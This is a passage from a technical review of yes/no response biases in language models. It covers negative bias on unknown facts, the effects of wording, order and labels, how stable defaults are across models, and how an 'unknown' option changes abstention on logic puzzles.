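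However, a guess from base rates is part of $k$, so negating the claim should reverse the answer. If the village is probably not in Latvia, the model should answer "yes" to "The village is not in Latvia". Base rates can therefore explain a "no" to the plain claim, but not a "no" to both the claim and its negation.

However, a model that guesses "no" to the plain claim and then overlooks the word "not" would say "no" again. Yoon and colleagues found that current models often repeat their answer under negation, so this is a serious possibility for any pair that uses "not". It can be checked with known facts, as described above.

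The yes/no questions in the study by Song and colleagues did not come in negated pairs, so they cannot show how often a model would answer "no" to both a claim and its negation. In the choice form, the model picks between a statement and its negation. If a model answers "no" because it assigns the claim a low probability, it should pick the negated statement about as often. Llama answered "no" for 77% of the absent facts but picked the negated statement for 42%, and the figures for GPT-4o were 64% and 42%. Both models picked the affirmative statement more often, so base rates cannot explain their "no" answers. Base rates may partly explain Qwen's, since it picked the negated statement 63% of the time.

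### A preference for the word "no", or caution?

Two explanations predict that a model will answer "no" to both halves. One is that the model prefers the word "no" itself. The other is caution, meaning that the model rejects any sentence that lacks support of its own. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a village X that the model knows nothing about.

| Explanation | "Is X in Latvia?" | "Is X not in Latvia?" | Choice between the two statements | "Is X in Latvia? (A) Yes (B) No" |
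|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from base rates | no | yes | the negated one | B |
| Preference for writing "no" | no | no | no lean | little or no lean |
| Caution about unsupported claims | no | no | no lean | B |

The score from Song and colleagues compares models' answers in the yes/no form with their choices between statements. The researchers interpret it as evidence that models react to the form of a negative answer and not to its meaning, but caution would produce the same difference. When choosing between statements, a cautious model has no support for either, so it would not favour the negated one.

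The version in the last column separates the two, and Song and colleagues ran it. When the model answered with the letter for "Yes" or "No" instead of the word, $\Delta$ was lower in most cases, except in Mistral. This supports a preference for writing "no", but it isn't conclusive. "Yes" comes first in their example, and if the order never changed, a preference for the first option would also lower $\Delta$.

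*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a much larger experiment on moral dilemmas, controlled for the order of the options. It measured each effect on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a pull towards the word "no" or towards the option printed last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had a word effect of −0.70 and an order effect of −0.21, but almost no preference between approving and disapproving once letters replaced the words. A fairly recent model can therefore strongly prefer one word. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, however, showed almost no word effect but a clear preference for approving. Moral dilemmas have no stored answer to retrieve, so these figures don't measure how often models answer "yes" or "no" to questions about obscure facts.

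Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also concluded that models prefer the word "no" regardless of its meaning. He had five models, including GPT-4o, classify legal texts. One prompt offered two labels, another asked whether the first label applied, and another asked whether the model disagreed that it applied. In English, GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. It said "no" 2,145 times when asked whether the first label applied and 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed.

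Braun compares the 1,476 "no" answers with the 1,265 choices of the second label and counts this as an increase in "no". This comparison is wrong for a question about disagreement, where "no" means accepting the first label, so a consistent model would have said it 2,129 times. By that standard, all five models said "no" less often. They rejected the label more often in both wordings, which fits caution better than a preference for the word "no", although they may simply have had trouble with "disagree". Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

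Earlier work in which models were given a text also suggests that their tendency to answer negatively is not limited to the word "no". In *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2024) gave models a passage and asked whether the statement "The answer to the question … is 'Yes'" was true or false. They then asked the same thing with "No" in place of "Yes". When the question was whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen, ChatGPT answered "False" to both statements.

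| Model | True statements wrongly rejected | False statements wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 27% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% |

ChatGPT must have answered "False" to both statements in at least 24% of all pairs, because only those pairs can produce its surplus of wrong rejections. A pair with both answers wrong adds one wrong rejection and one wrong acceptance, so it doesn't change the surplus. The statements in a pair differed only in the answer they stated, so overlooking "not" can't explain the result. ChatGPT also replied "False" rather than "no".

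When Song and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the passage and the statement before judging them, the share of true statements it wrongly rejected rose from 26% to 45%. During the rewriting, GPT-4 tended to report that there was no information related to the question. This shows how a model can deny a statement after failing to find relevant information. The experiment didn't test facts missing from the model's parameters, since the passage contained the relevant facts.

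The later study has a similar example from parametric knowledge. GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. With step-by-step reasoning, it correctly named the author, Matt Cohen, but changed its answer to "no", writing that no widely available information indicated he had attended. This suggests that the model answered "no" for lack of evidence, but it is a single case, and a written explanation may not reflect what produced the answer.

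Qwen's use of "Unanswerable" is also hard to explain if its "no" simply reflected a belief that the claim was false. On known facts where "no" was correct, 60% of Qwen's "no" replies changed once "Unanswerable" was available. In the choice form, only 9% of its correct choices of the negated statement changed. Its "no" seems to have been a weaker claim than "she did not play Penny", as one would expect if "no" often meant "not established". But "Unanswerable" also sounds negative, so a preference for negative wording could explain some of the shift.

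Caution and a preference for the word "no" probably both contribute, in proportions that differ between models. Min and colleagues found that models often treat an incomplete list as a reason to answer "no", which makes caution plausible. The results with letters are difficult to explain without some preference for the word.

### Attention to the printed "No"

*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mechanism inside the network that could produce a preference for "no". Prompts for yes/no questions usually contain an instruction such as "you MUST answer Yes or No". If some attention heads attend more to the "No" in that instruction than to the "Yes", they may make "No" the more likely output.

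The negative attention score measures this for each head. Let $A_{i,\text{Yes}}$ and $A_{i,\text{No}}$ be the attention that the token at position $i$ gives to the two printed words. The score adds up, over all positions after the instruction,

$$\left(A_{i,\text{Yes}} + A_{i,\text{No}}\right)\log\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}}$$

If a token gives 2% of its attention to "Yes" and 8% to "No", it contributes $0.10 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$. If the two percentages are swapped, it contributes −0.14. A token that gives almost no attention to either word contributes almost nothing. The model's score is the sum of the scores of all its heads.

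In four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between this total and the model's confidence in "no" ranged from 0.36 to 0.63. The lists of the 100 highest-scoring heads overlapped by 74–80% between datasets with different kinds of question, so these heads seem to react to the answer format more than to the subject. But the correlation doesn't show which causes the other, because a model that is already likely to answer "no" might attend to the printed word as a result.

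Yu and colleagues also retrained the highest-scoring attention heads, up to 30 per model, changing only the weights that determine where a head attends. They trained on questions where the model had given the correct answer in open form but rejected the same answer in yes/no form.

On mathematical word problems, Llama-3-8B's precision and recall imply that it answered "yes" to about 29% of the questions before training and about 79% afterwards. Its accuracy rose only from 53.7% to 54.5%, so the training mostly changed its default from "no" to "yes" and barely changed its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On MuSiQue, where Llama was more often right to begin with, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.7%.

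This is better evidence of a causal role than the correlation, but every training example had "Yes" as its target, and such training could push a model towards "yes" through almost any component. As a control, Yu and colleagues retrained randomly chosen heads, which usually gave worse results. The effect of the targeted training also carried over to prompts with "True" and "False", words absent from the training instruction, so the heads may support negative answers in general, not only the word "No".

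Attention to "No" does not explain why models lean further toward "no" when they lack a fact. Song and colleagues computed the average score per token for each group of facts. In Llama, the score fell slightly, from 5.88 for known facts to 5.74 for facts the model got wrong and 5.71 for absent facts, while the share of "no" replies rose from 55% on known facts to 77% on absent ones. In Qwen, however, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.98.

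Llama's result fits hypothesis A, in which a constant bias towards "no" has more effect when the evidence is weak. In the experiment on moral dilemmas, the wording of the question similarly made a large difference when a model was nearly undecided, but little difference when it clearly favoured one course of action. Neither result requires a separate signal for missing knowledge. Qwen's rising score could reflect such a signal, or it could reflect the "no" that the network was about to give.

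## Is the default answer a stable property of a model?

In the experiment by Song and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to 91% of the questions about facts it reported not knowing. Qwen may tend to answer "no" whenever it lacks a fact, whatever the subject and the wording. The tendency may also depend on the prompt used in that experiment, and Qwen might answer "yes" to the same questions with a different one. Anyone who wants to correct for a default, or to compare models by it, needs to know how consistent it is across prompts.

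### Tests of stability

A default is a property of the model only if $b$, the part of the yes/no score that doesn't depend on the claim, stays similar across unknown items and wordings. A model can pass some tests of this and fail others.

| Test | What changes between measurements |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing except chance, because the model samples its answer |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the question, but not its meaning |
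| Topic | The subject of the questions |
| Language | The language of the question and of the answer words |
| Labels and order | Letters or symbols replace "yes" and "no", or the prompt prints "no" before "yes" |
| Tuning | A version trained to follow instructions replaces the base model, which has only learned to continue text |
| Version | A newer release replaces the model |

Tuned and newer versions of a model have different weights, so a default that disappears in the next release may still have been a stable property of the old one.

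To put a number on stability, a researcher can compare the variation between models with the variation within one model. Suppose model P has a $b$ of −1.2 with one wording and −0.8 with another, while model Q has 0.4 and 0.8. The two models average −1.0 and 0.6, which is 0.8 on either side of the overall average, so the variance between models is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Each wording lies 0.2 from its own model's average, so the variance within models is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The share of the variation that belongs to the models is

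$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 0.94$$

If we exchange two of the four numbers, so that P has −1.2 and 0.8 and Q has −0.8 with the second wording, both models average −0.2 and the share falls to zero. A second experiment might still reproduce all four numbers, but the name of the model no longer predicts the answer unless one also knows the wording. If a new wording moves every model by the same amount, part of the default comes from the wording, but the differences between the models stay the same.

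Most studies count answers instead of measuring $b$, which complicates the comparison. A default changes an answer only when it outweighs the evidence, so the same $b$ can look large on hard questions and small on easy ones. A switch from favoring yes to favoring no, or the reverse, is more informative, at least if the question set contains equally many true and false claims and the evidence is about equally strong for both.

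The published tests also mostly use questions that the models have some basis for answering, so they are better evidence of how stable a model's lean toward yes or no is than of which way it leans on obscure facts.

### Repeating and rewording the question

The easiest test of stability for a model to pass is giving the same answer when a prompt is repeated. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang repeated some prompts to three models after a few days or weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%.

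But a lean can repeat reliably and still depend on the wording. Huang also had the models rate moral choices on numerical scales, using 24 forms of the question that varied the scale, the wording and which end meant "acceptable". In the median configuration, 90.2% of the variation across forms came from the forms themselves and 9.8% from chance differences between repeated answers. Asking one form of the question a thousand times therefore gives a very precise estimate of the lean for that form only.

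This limits what one can conclude from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), the study that prompted Huang's experiment. The study gave models two versions of each moral dilemma, with "yes" endorsing one action in the first and the opposite action in the second. By Huang's account, models often gave the same reply to both, much more than people do, and did so consistently when asked again. That consistency rules out chance but doesn't show that the models would behave the same way with other wordings.

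Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model says "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, by Hasan, Greff and Grissom, compares "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?", and "invalid" with "not valid". These changes don't affect the logic or the right answers. The table shows how often some of the 29 models said "yes".

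| Model | "incorrect" or "invalid" | "not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 24% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 98% | 98% |

"Is it not correct that…?" is not quite a fair paraphrase because, as Hasan and colleagues point out, it can sound like an invitation to agree, much like "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?". So some of the shift is a change in how the models interpret the question, and their defaults could have stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1-32B, run with its reasoning turned off, has the most stable lean in the table, but only because it said "yes" to nearly everything.

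### Changing the topic and the prompt format

In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) tested 16 open-weight models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo) on two sets of yes/no questions. The COMPS questions are about the properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun or whether a trolley does. Each EWoK question follows a description of a situation, as in "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" In both sets, half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so the lean is the number of "yes" replies minus the number of "no" replies, divided by the number of questions.

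The direction of a model's lean changed easily with the question set and the prompt, although models within a family always leaned the same way when both were fixed. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards "yes" on COMPS, and three of them leaned towards "no" on EWoK. Adding an instruction and two example answers, one "yes" and one "no", changed MPT's slight lean towards "yes" on COMPS to a lean towards "no", and reversed Falcon's lean on EWoK.

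Bhatt and Ivanova then tried to correct the lean in two ways. First, they measured each model's preference between "yes" and "no" before it was given any question, and subtracted this from its scores. If the default were a fixed preference for one word, this should have removed the lean. With the bare questions, however, it reversed the average lean, leaving it about half as large as the original on COMPS and a third as large on EWoK. With the examples in the prompt, it removed only 56% of the lean on COMPS, and on EWoK it reversed the lean, leaving it about as large as the original. The second correction, estimated from other questions in the same set, came within about 10% of removing the lean exactly.

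An empty prompt is an unusual context, so it may have been a poor way to measure the default. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, made a fairer comparison with 12 newer open-weight models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They averaged each answer option's log-probability over a balanced set of questions, then subtracted that average from the option's log-probability on new questions. In a balanced set, the evidence for true and false claims roughly cancels, so for yes/no questions the difference between the "yes" and "no" averages estimates $b$.

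On the yes/no sets, all the models leaned moderately towards "no" when the prompt included examples. To see what this lean depended on, Bhatt and Ivanova estimated the correction in one setting and applied it in another that differed in only one respect. They counted a transfer as successful if it achieved at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain of a correction estimated for the new setting. The last column gives the average change in the answers' distance from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1.

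| Where the correction came from | Successful transfers | Average change in bias |
|---|---|---|
| Another dataset, with the same model and prompt | 200 of 912 (22%) | −0.025 |
| Another model in the family, with the same dataset and prompt | 105 of 1,008 (10%) | +0.030 |
| Another prompt, with the same model and dataset | 65 of 624 (10%) | +0.014 |

Corrections succeeded equally rarely when transferred between prompts and between models, and a correction from another prompt made the bias slightly worse on average. If $b$ were a property of the model, corrections should have transferred well between prompts and poorly between models. The criterion for success is strict, because a correction can remove the bias and still fail if it doesn't also raise accuracy by a small amount. The figures also include multiple-choice questions and questions about whether one sentence follows from another,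 so they don't measure the success rate for "yes" and "no" alone.

The probability-operator benchmark gives every model the same prompts, yet the models' answers lean in different directions. Averaged over all inferences, 15 models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". On a scale from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes"), their scores ranged from −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B to +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the bias is a property of the model, because its average size stays between 0.42 and 0.62 on all 13 types of inference.

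Individual models can change direction even when the average size of their lean stays steady. On the inference from "probably" to "might", 28 models leaned towards "yes", but only 12 did on the inference from "might" to "probably", so at least 16 models changed direction. Some of these changes may have come from missed negations, because accuracy on the inference from "probably" to "might" was 42 percentage points lower for negated questions than for plain ones.

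The results for facts that models lack are somewhat more consistent across topics. Song and colleagues computed a negative bias score for absent facts in Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o, and it was positive in 20 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. All of these results used the same basic format, so they support stability across topics but not across prompts.

### Changing the language

Braun asked models English questions in two forms, as a choice between two options, such as "Valid" or "Void", and as a yes/no question about the first option. Answering "no" is equivalent to choosing the second option, but models answered "no" between 31% and 203% more often than they chose the second option, depending on the model. These percentages depend heavily on how rarely models chose the second option to begin with, so the table gives the change in its share of all answers, in percentage points.

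| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +27 | +54 | −16 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +41 | +48 | +15 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +17 | +5 | +22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +15 | −2 | +23 |
| GPT-4o | +26 | −20 | +12 |

The share of "no" rose in 12 of the 15 cases. Mistral and Gemma moved towards "no" in all three languages, while GPT-4o moved away from it in German and Llama-3.1-8B in Polish. A model's lean in English is therefore a poor guide to its lean in another language.

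It is unclear how much of this is due to language. The German and Polish questions are about different contract clauses from the English ones, so the topic changed along with the language, and Braun used only one prompt for each way of asking. The figures also include any preference the model had between the two named options. If GPT-4o favoured the word "Void" in German, its share of second options would have fallen in the yes/no form even without any lean towards "yes". Translated claim pairs would avoid both the change of topic and the effect of such a preference.

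### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

If a prompt asks "Do you approve of the plan? Answer yes or no", a model that answers "yes" endorses the plan, uses the word "yes" and picks the option printed first. Any of these could explain its answer. An experimenter can separate them by crossing them, which means varying each one independently so that all the combinations occur.

Huang did this with 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Some models ran at several levels of reasoning, so there were 23 configurations, which received 1.35 million requests in total. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18. The number of requests makes the estimates for these dilemmas precise, but 18 is a small sample of the moral questions one could ask.

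One part of the experiment replaces "approve" with "oppose" and prints the options as "yes or no" or "no or yes". For each printed order, the lean is

$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{approve}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{oppose}) - 1$$

This is zero if the model treats the two questions as opposites, −1 if it always answers "no" and 1 if it always answers "yes". Averaging the two orders cancels the effect of position, and half their difference isolates it:

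$$\text{word} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a $d$ of −0.91 when "yes" came first and −0.49 when "no" did. The formulas give the word effect of −0.70 and the position effect of −0.21 mentioned earlier. These figures are less certain than the others because only 43% of the planned sets of answers were complete and readable.

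In this part, "no" is still both a word and a rejection of what the question proposes. So Huang also had the models answer with letters, in prompts such as "A for yes or B for no", and varied the letters' meaning and order. Preferences for a letter or a position then cancel out, leaving a tendency to affirm or reject the proposal itself, which Huang calls verdict attachment. On factual questions, a negative value would correspond to caution about unsupported claims.

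The table compares the ordinary test with this measure for five models without reasoning.

| Model | Words, in the order "yes or no" | Verdict, measured with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | +0.42 |

A test that used only "yes" and "no" would have shown almost no default in Luna, and one that used only letters would have missed Sonnet 4.5's strong lean.

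Luna's tendency to affirm persisted when the answer labels changed but weakened when the questions were reworded. It reappeared in all 15 measurements with numbers, symbols and other labels, and at all three levels of reasoning. Huang then replaced the change from "approve" to "oppose" with whole questions about opposite actions, as in the study by Cheung and colleagues. Luna's verdict effect fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was no longer clearly different from zero, and a lean towards the word "no" appeared (−0.29, compared with −0.03 before). The two Claude models that Huang retested already leaned towards the word "no", though this lean had not survived a change from words to letters. With the new questions it became stronger, going from −0.70 to −0.85 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.40 to −0.58 in Haiku 4.5.

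The best evidence that a default can carry over to new content comes from Haiku. Huang used its answers to the original dilemmas to predict its average lean on ten new ones, half of them about AI. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the actual effect was −0.49; the predicted position effect was −0.37 and the actual effect was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, assuming that the old average still held would have been more accurate.

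### When a small lean hides a large default

A model with firm opinions can have a strong default that rarely changes its answers. To take this into account, Huang used the numerical ratings to estimate the model's stance $\theta$ on each dilemma, from −1 to 1. The probability that the model favours a given action is then

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $m$ is the push from the answer format and $s$ says how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. The sign depends on whether the push works for or against the action. This is the additive model again, with $k = \theta/s$ and $b = m/s$.

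GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no lean towards either word, so its default was probably small. Gemini 3 Flash also had an average lean near zero, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. Its fitted $b$ is about −1.2, a default towards "no" that its firm stances mostly hid. This estimate is uncertain because it depends so much on three dilemmas, but it shows why a test on questions with clear answers can miss a default. If a model lacks a fact, $k$ is close to zero, and a $b$ of −1.2 would make "no" about three times as likely as "yes".

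### What carries over from moral questions to unknown facts

Moral dilemmas differ from unknown facts because they have no stored answer to retrieve. A model may be undecided about a dilemma because it has strong reasons on both sides, whereas it has almost no information about an obscure fact. "Approve" and "oppose" are also not exact opposites, because someone neutral could honestly answer "no" to both.

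An experimenter could use the same method on obscure facts, crossing claims and their negations with words, letters and printed order. The answer word or its position can probably also decide an answer when the evidence is weak for any reason. But the sizes and directions in the table above don't carry over to obscure facts, and neither does the ranking of the models. If a network has a separate signal for missing knowledge and this signal favours "no", moral dilemmas would probably not activate it, so the default on obscure facts could be quite different.

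### Model size, tuning and new versions

Larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly. In *RBCorr*, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave its favoured answer to 91% of the reading-comprehension questions, compared with 63% for the tuned version. On COMPS, the figures were 69% and 54%. The 2025 study by Bhatt and Ivanova also found that tuned models leaned less towards one answer, by 0.04 to 0.17 on average. These models also tend to answer more accurately, so a smaller lean may reflect stronger evidence rather than a weaker default.

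Models of different sizes from the same family don't always lean in the same direction, so one can't predict a model's direction from its family name. On the probability-operator benchmark, the six Qwen3 models lean by +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17, from smallest to largest. The lean tends to shrink as the models grow.

A default can also disappear between releases. In Huang's experiment, Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered "no", while Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes". A default can change with a model's settings too. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's lean moved 0.70 closer to zero. As Luna's reasoning increased, its verdict effect fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, while its result on the ordinary yes/no test barely changed.

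*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports a trend across versions in how much a confident tag such as "right?" changes a model's agreement compared with a neutral question. The tag raised agreement by 4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but lowered it by 8 in GPT-4o, 16 in GPT-4.1 and 28 in GPT-5.6 Luna. Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters removed part of the older models' agreement, which suggests they had a habit of saying "yes". The newer models' resistance to the tag remained. This is mainly a trend in how models react to pressure from the user, so it doesn't conflict with Huang's finding that neither release date nor size predicted a model's pattern of leans.

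### A trait or an effect of the format?

If a default is a trait of the model, its direction should stay the same when the wording and topic change, but if it is an effect of the format, the same prompt should push different models in the same direction. There is evidence for both. Haiku 4.5 leaned the same way on new dilemmas, and identical prompts produced opposite leans in different models. But all five of Braun's models moved towards "no" in English, and all four families in the 2025 study leaned towards "yes" on the bare COMPS questions.

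Neither explanation accounts for cases where the same prompt change affected models differently. Rewording the moral questions strengthened Sonnet 4.5's lean towards "no" but largely removed Luna's tendency to affirm. These results suggest that most defaults depend on both the model and the prompt format. They can be highly reproducible, but only if both stay the same. Huang reaches a similar conclusion, calling the shift "real but not a trait".

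This makes it risky to conclude from a single format that a model "says no when it doesn't know". Anyone correcting for the default should estimate it with the exact prompt they will use, on balanced questions of the same kind. For obscure facts, nobody seems to have measured how much of the variation in $b$ is between models and how much is within them.

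## What changes when "unknown" is an allowed answer?

A model that must answer "yes" or "no" cannot show that it lacks a fact. Allowing it to answer "unknown" would reveal which facts it lacks if it chose that answer only when it didn't know. But the option could also introduce a new bias, where the model chooses "unknown" for questions it could have answered.

### A third answer with its own default

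The additive model extends easily to three answers. Let $u$ be the raw score of "unknown" minus the average of the raw scores of "yes" and "no". The yes/no score $s = k + b$ is the gap between those two, so the higher one lies $|s|/2$ above their average. The model answers "unknown" when

$$u > \frac{|k+b|}{2}$$

Suppose $u$ is always 0.8 and $b$ is zero. The model then answers "unknown" whenever $k$ lies between −1.6 and 1.6, which happens mostly on facts it lacks. Hypothesis A, in which the network does not separately represent missing knowledge, therefore also predicts more "unknown" answers on obscure facts. Evidence for hypothesis C would have to show that $u$ itself rises when knowledge is missing.

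A fixed $u$ is probably too simple, though. If $u$ were fixed, a model that leans towards "no" should switch its few hesitant "yes" replies to "Unanswerable" first, but Song and colleagues found that "no" replies switched more readily.

### Adding "unknown" to questions that have an answer

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measures how often models choose "unknown" when it is never correct. Most of the ten stages in the latest version use DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The true/false questions are logic puzzles from FLD, which a program generated with proofs of up to 20 steps, and FOLIO, which people wrote. Each prompt contains all the premises, so the questions test reasoning rather than recall. The main test used 500 questions from each set, half true and half false.

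In the first stage, models could answer only "true" or "false". The second stage added "unknown" (or "uncertain" on FOLIO). The last column, calculated from the study's figures, excludes questions on which the model abstained.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy without "unknown" | Accuracy with it | "Unknown" answers | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
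| | GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| | GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
| | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

On average, the models answered "unknown" to 34.5% of the questions, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation, but they count every "unknown" as an error. When the models gave any other answer, they were right more often than when "unknown" wasn't allowed, so the option removed many mistakes as well as correct answers.

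The same option had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine, school subjects and logic. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and no model chose "unknown" for more than 7.4% of the questions in any set.

This contrast has several possible causes. The true/false prompt changed in two places, including its instruction, which went from "true or false" to "true, false, or undetermined", while the multiple-choice prompt only gained a fifth option. The subject matter also differs, since a set of premises often leaves a conclusion open, whereas an exam question normally has a right answer among its options. A model could reasonably take "undetermined" as a hint that some puzzles have no definite answer.

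### Changing the label

Later stages kept the third option but changed how the prompt presented it. The table shows the largest change in the "unknown" rate for any model and question set.

| Change to the true/false prompt | Largest change in abstention |
|---|---|
| Letters A, B and C stand for the three answers | 6.3 points |
| "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" replaces "unknown" | no significant change |
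| "Triangular" or "Cerulean" replaces "unknown" | 6.2 points |
| The option comes first or second instead of last | 4.1 points |
| The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, rises from 0 to 2 | 7.4 points |

These changes are small compared with the average of 34.5% that the option itself produced. Labels and order seem to affect the tendency to abstain much less than they affect the lean towards "yes" or "no".

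Ling and colleagues conclude from the random-word results that an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means. However, the instruction still asked whether the hypothesis was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could work out that "Cerulean" meant "undetermined". In one response, the model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The result shows that the printed word matters little as long as the prompt makes its meaning clear. A test of a meaningless option would also have to remove "undetermined" from the instruction.

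### Could the models have answered?

To find out, Ling and colleagues returned to the questions on which a model had abstained and made it choose "true" or "false". It was right 66.1% of the time. If the model knew the answer to a share $\alpha$ of these questions and guessed on the rest, then

$$0.661 = \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}, \qquad \alpha = 2 \times 0.661 - 1 \approx 0.32$$

So the models could answer about a third of the questions they had called unknown. Ling and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because a model that is confidently wrong on some questions must be able to answer more of the others to reach the same accuracy. But the follow-up prompt also included an instruction to pay more attention and a statement that the question "can be reasoned out". Because the model got a second attempt and was told that an answer existed, part of the 32% may be new reasoning.

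The share also varied from about 5% to 67% between models and question sets. GPT-5.4-nano abstained most, on 69.4% of FLD, but when forced to choose, it got only 52.5% of those questions right, barely better than chance. Most of its "unknown" answers were therefore on puzzles it couldn't solve.

By the same algebra, its original accuracy of 61.9% would mean that it had been guessing on about 76% of FLD, more than it later abstained on. In all six rows of the first table, the model abstained on fewer questions than this estimate of its guesses. The estimate is too high if some of the errors were confident. Still, it suggests that the models did not clearly abstain too much overall, although they did abstain on some of the wrong questions.

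Ling and colleagues go further and argue that the reasoning and the middle layers preserve the correct answer, which the late layers then override. Their evidence for this is weaker. When the written reasoning ended in "unknown", a separate classifier read the correct conclusion from 40.6% of cases and the opposite conclusion from 37.4%, a difference that chance could explain. In one of their examples, GPT-5.4-nano found a five-fact proof when it had two options. When "unknown" was added as a third, it wrote that no fact supplied a step it needed, and stopped. The extra option seems to have ended the search early, so the late layers had no correct answer to override.

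They also examined three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open-weight model, by converting each layer's hidden state into output probabilities. Allowing "unknown" as an answer raised its log-probability mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. At the final layer, the rise was 11.7 in the version trained on example instructions, 5.4 in the base model and 0.6 in the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Any model that follows instructions should make a word more likely once the prompt allows it, so the rise doesn't prove an override. But the differences between versions suggest that instruction training strengthens the response. In the Gemma 4 family, tuned models abstained more than base models at the two smaller sizes, but the gap nearly closed at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

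According to a note in the paper, a partner company hosted the commercial models, and they performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact rates may not hold for the public ones.

### Two meanings of "unknown"

In a logic puzzle, "unknown" should mean that the premises leave the conclusion open. A model may also answer "unknown" because it couldn't work out the answer. Asking the model which case applies doesn't help much. When Ling and colleagues asked models this about their abstentions on solvable puzzles, the models attributed 94.6–100% of them to the question rather than to a failure to solve it.

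*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* calls the two meanings genuine and epistemic "unknown", and uses negation to reduce the epistemic kind. If the premises don't settle a claim, they don't settle its negation either, so if one is "unknown", the other must be too. The same is true of ignorance, since someone who doesn't know whether Riga is in Latvia also doesn't know whether it isn't.

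An ordinary lean towards "no" can break this rule. With $u = 0.8$, $k = 1$ and $b = -1$, the model answers "unknown" to the claim, which has a yes/no score of 0, but "no" to its negation, which scores −2. It answers "unknown" to both only if $|k| + |b|$ is smaller than $2u$.

The method asks about both a claim and its negation, and proceeds as follows:

1. If one answer is "true" and the other "false", it accepts them.
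2. If either answer is "unknown", it asks that question again and requests the missing premise if the model still can't decide.
3. If only one answer is then definite, it infers the other from it.
4. If both remain "unknown", it asks separately whether the premises imply the claim and whether they imply the negation. It changes the answer only if exactly one of these replies is "yes".

Two definite answers that contradict each other go back to the model, which has to choose between them.

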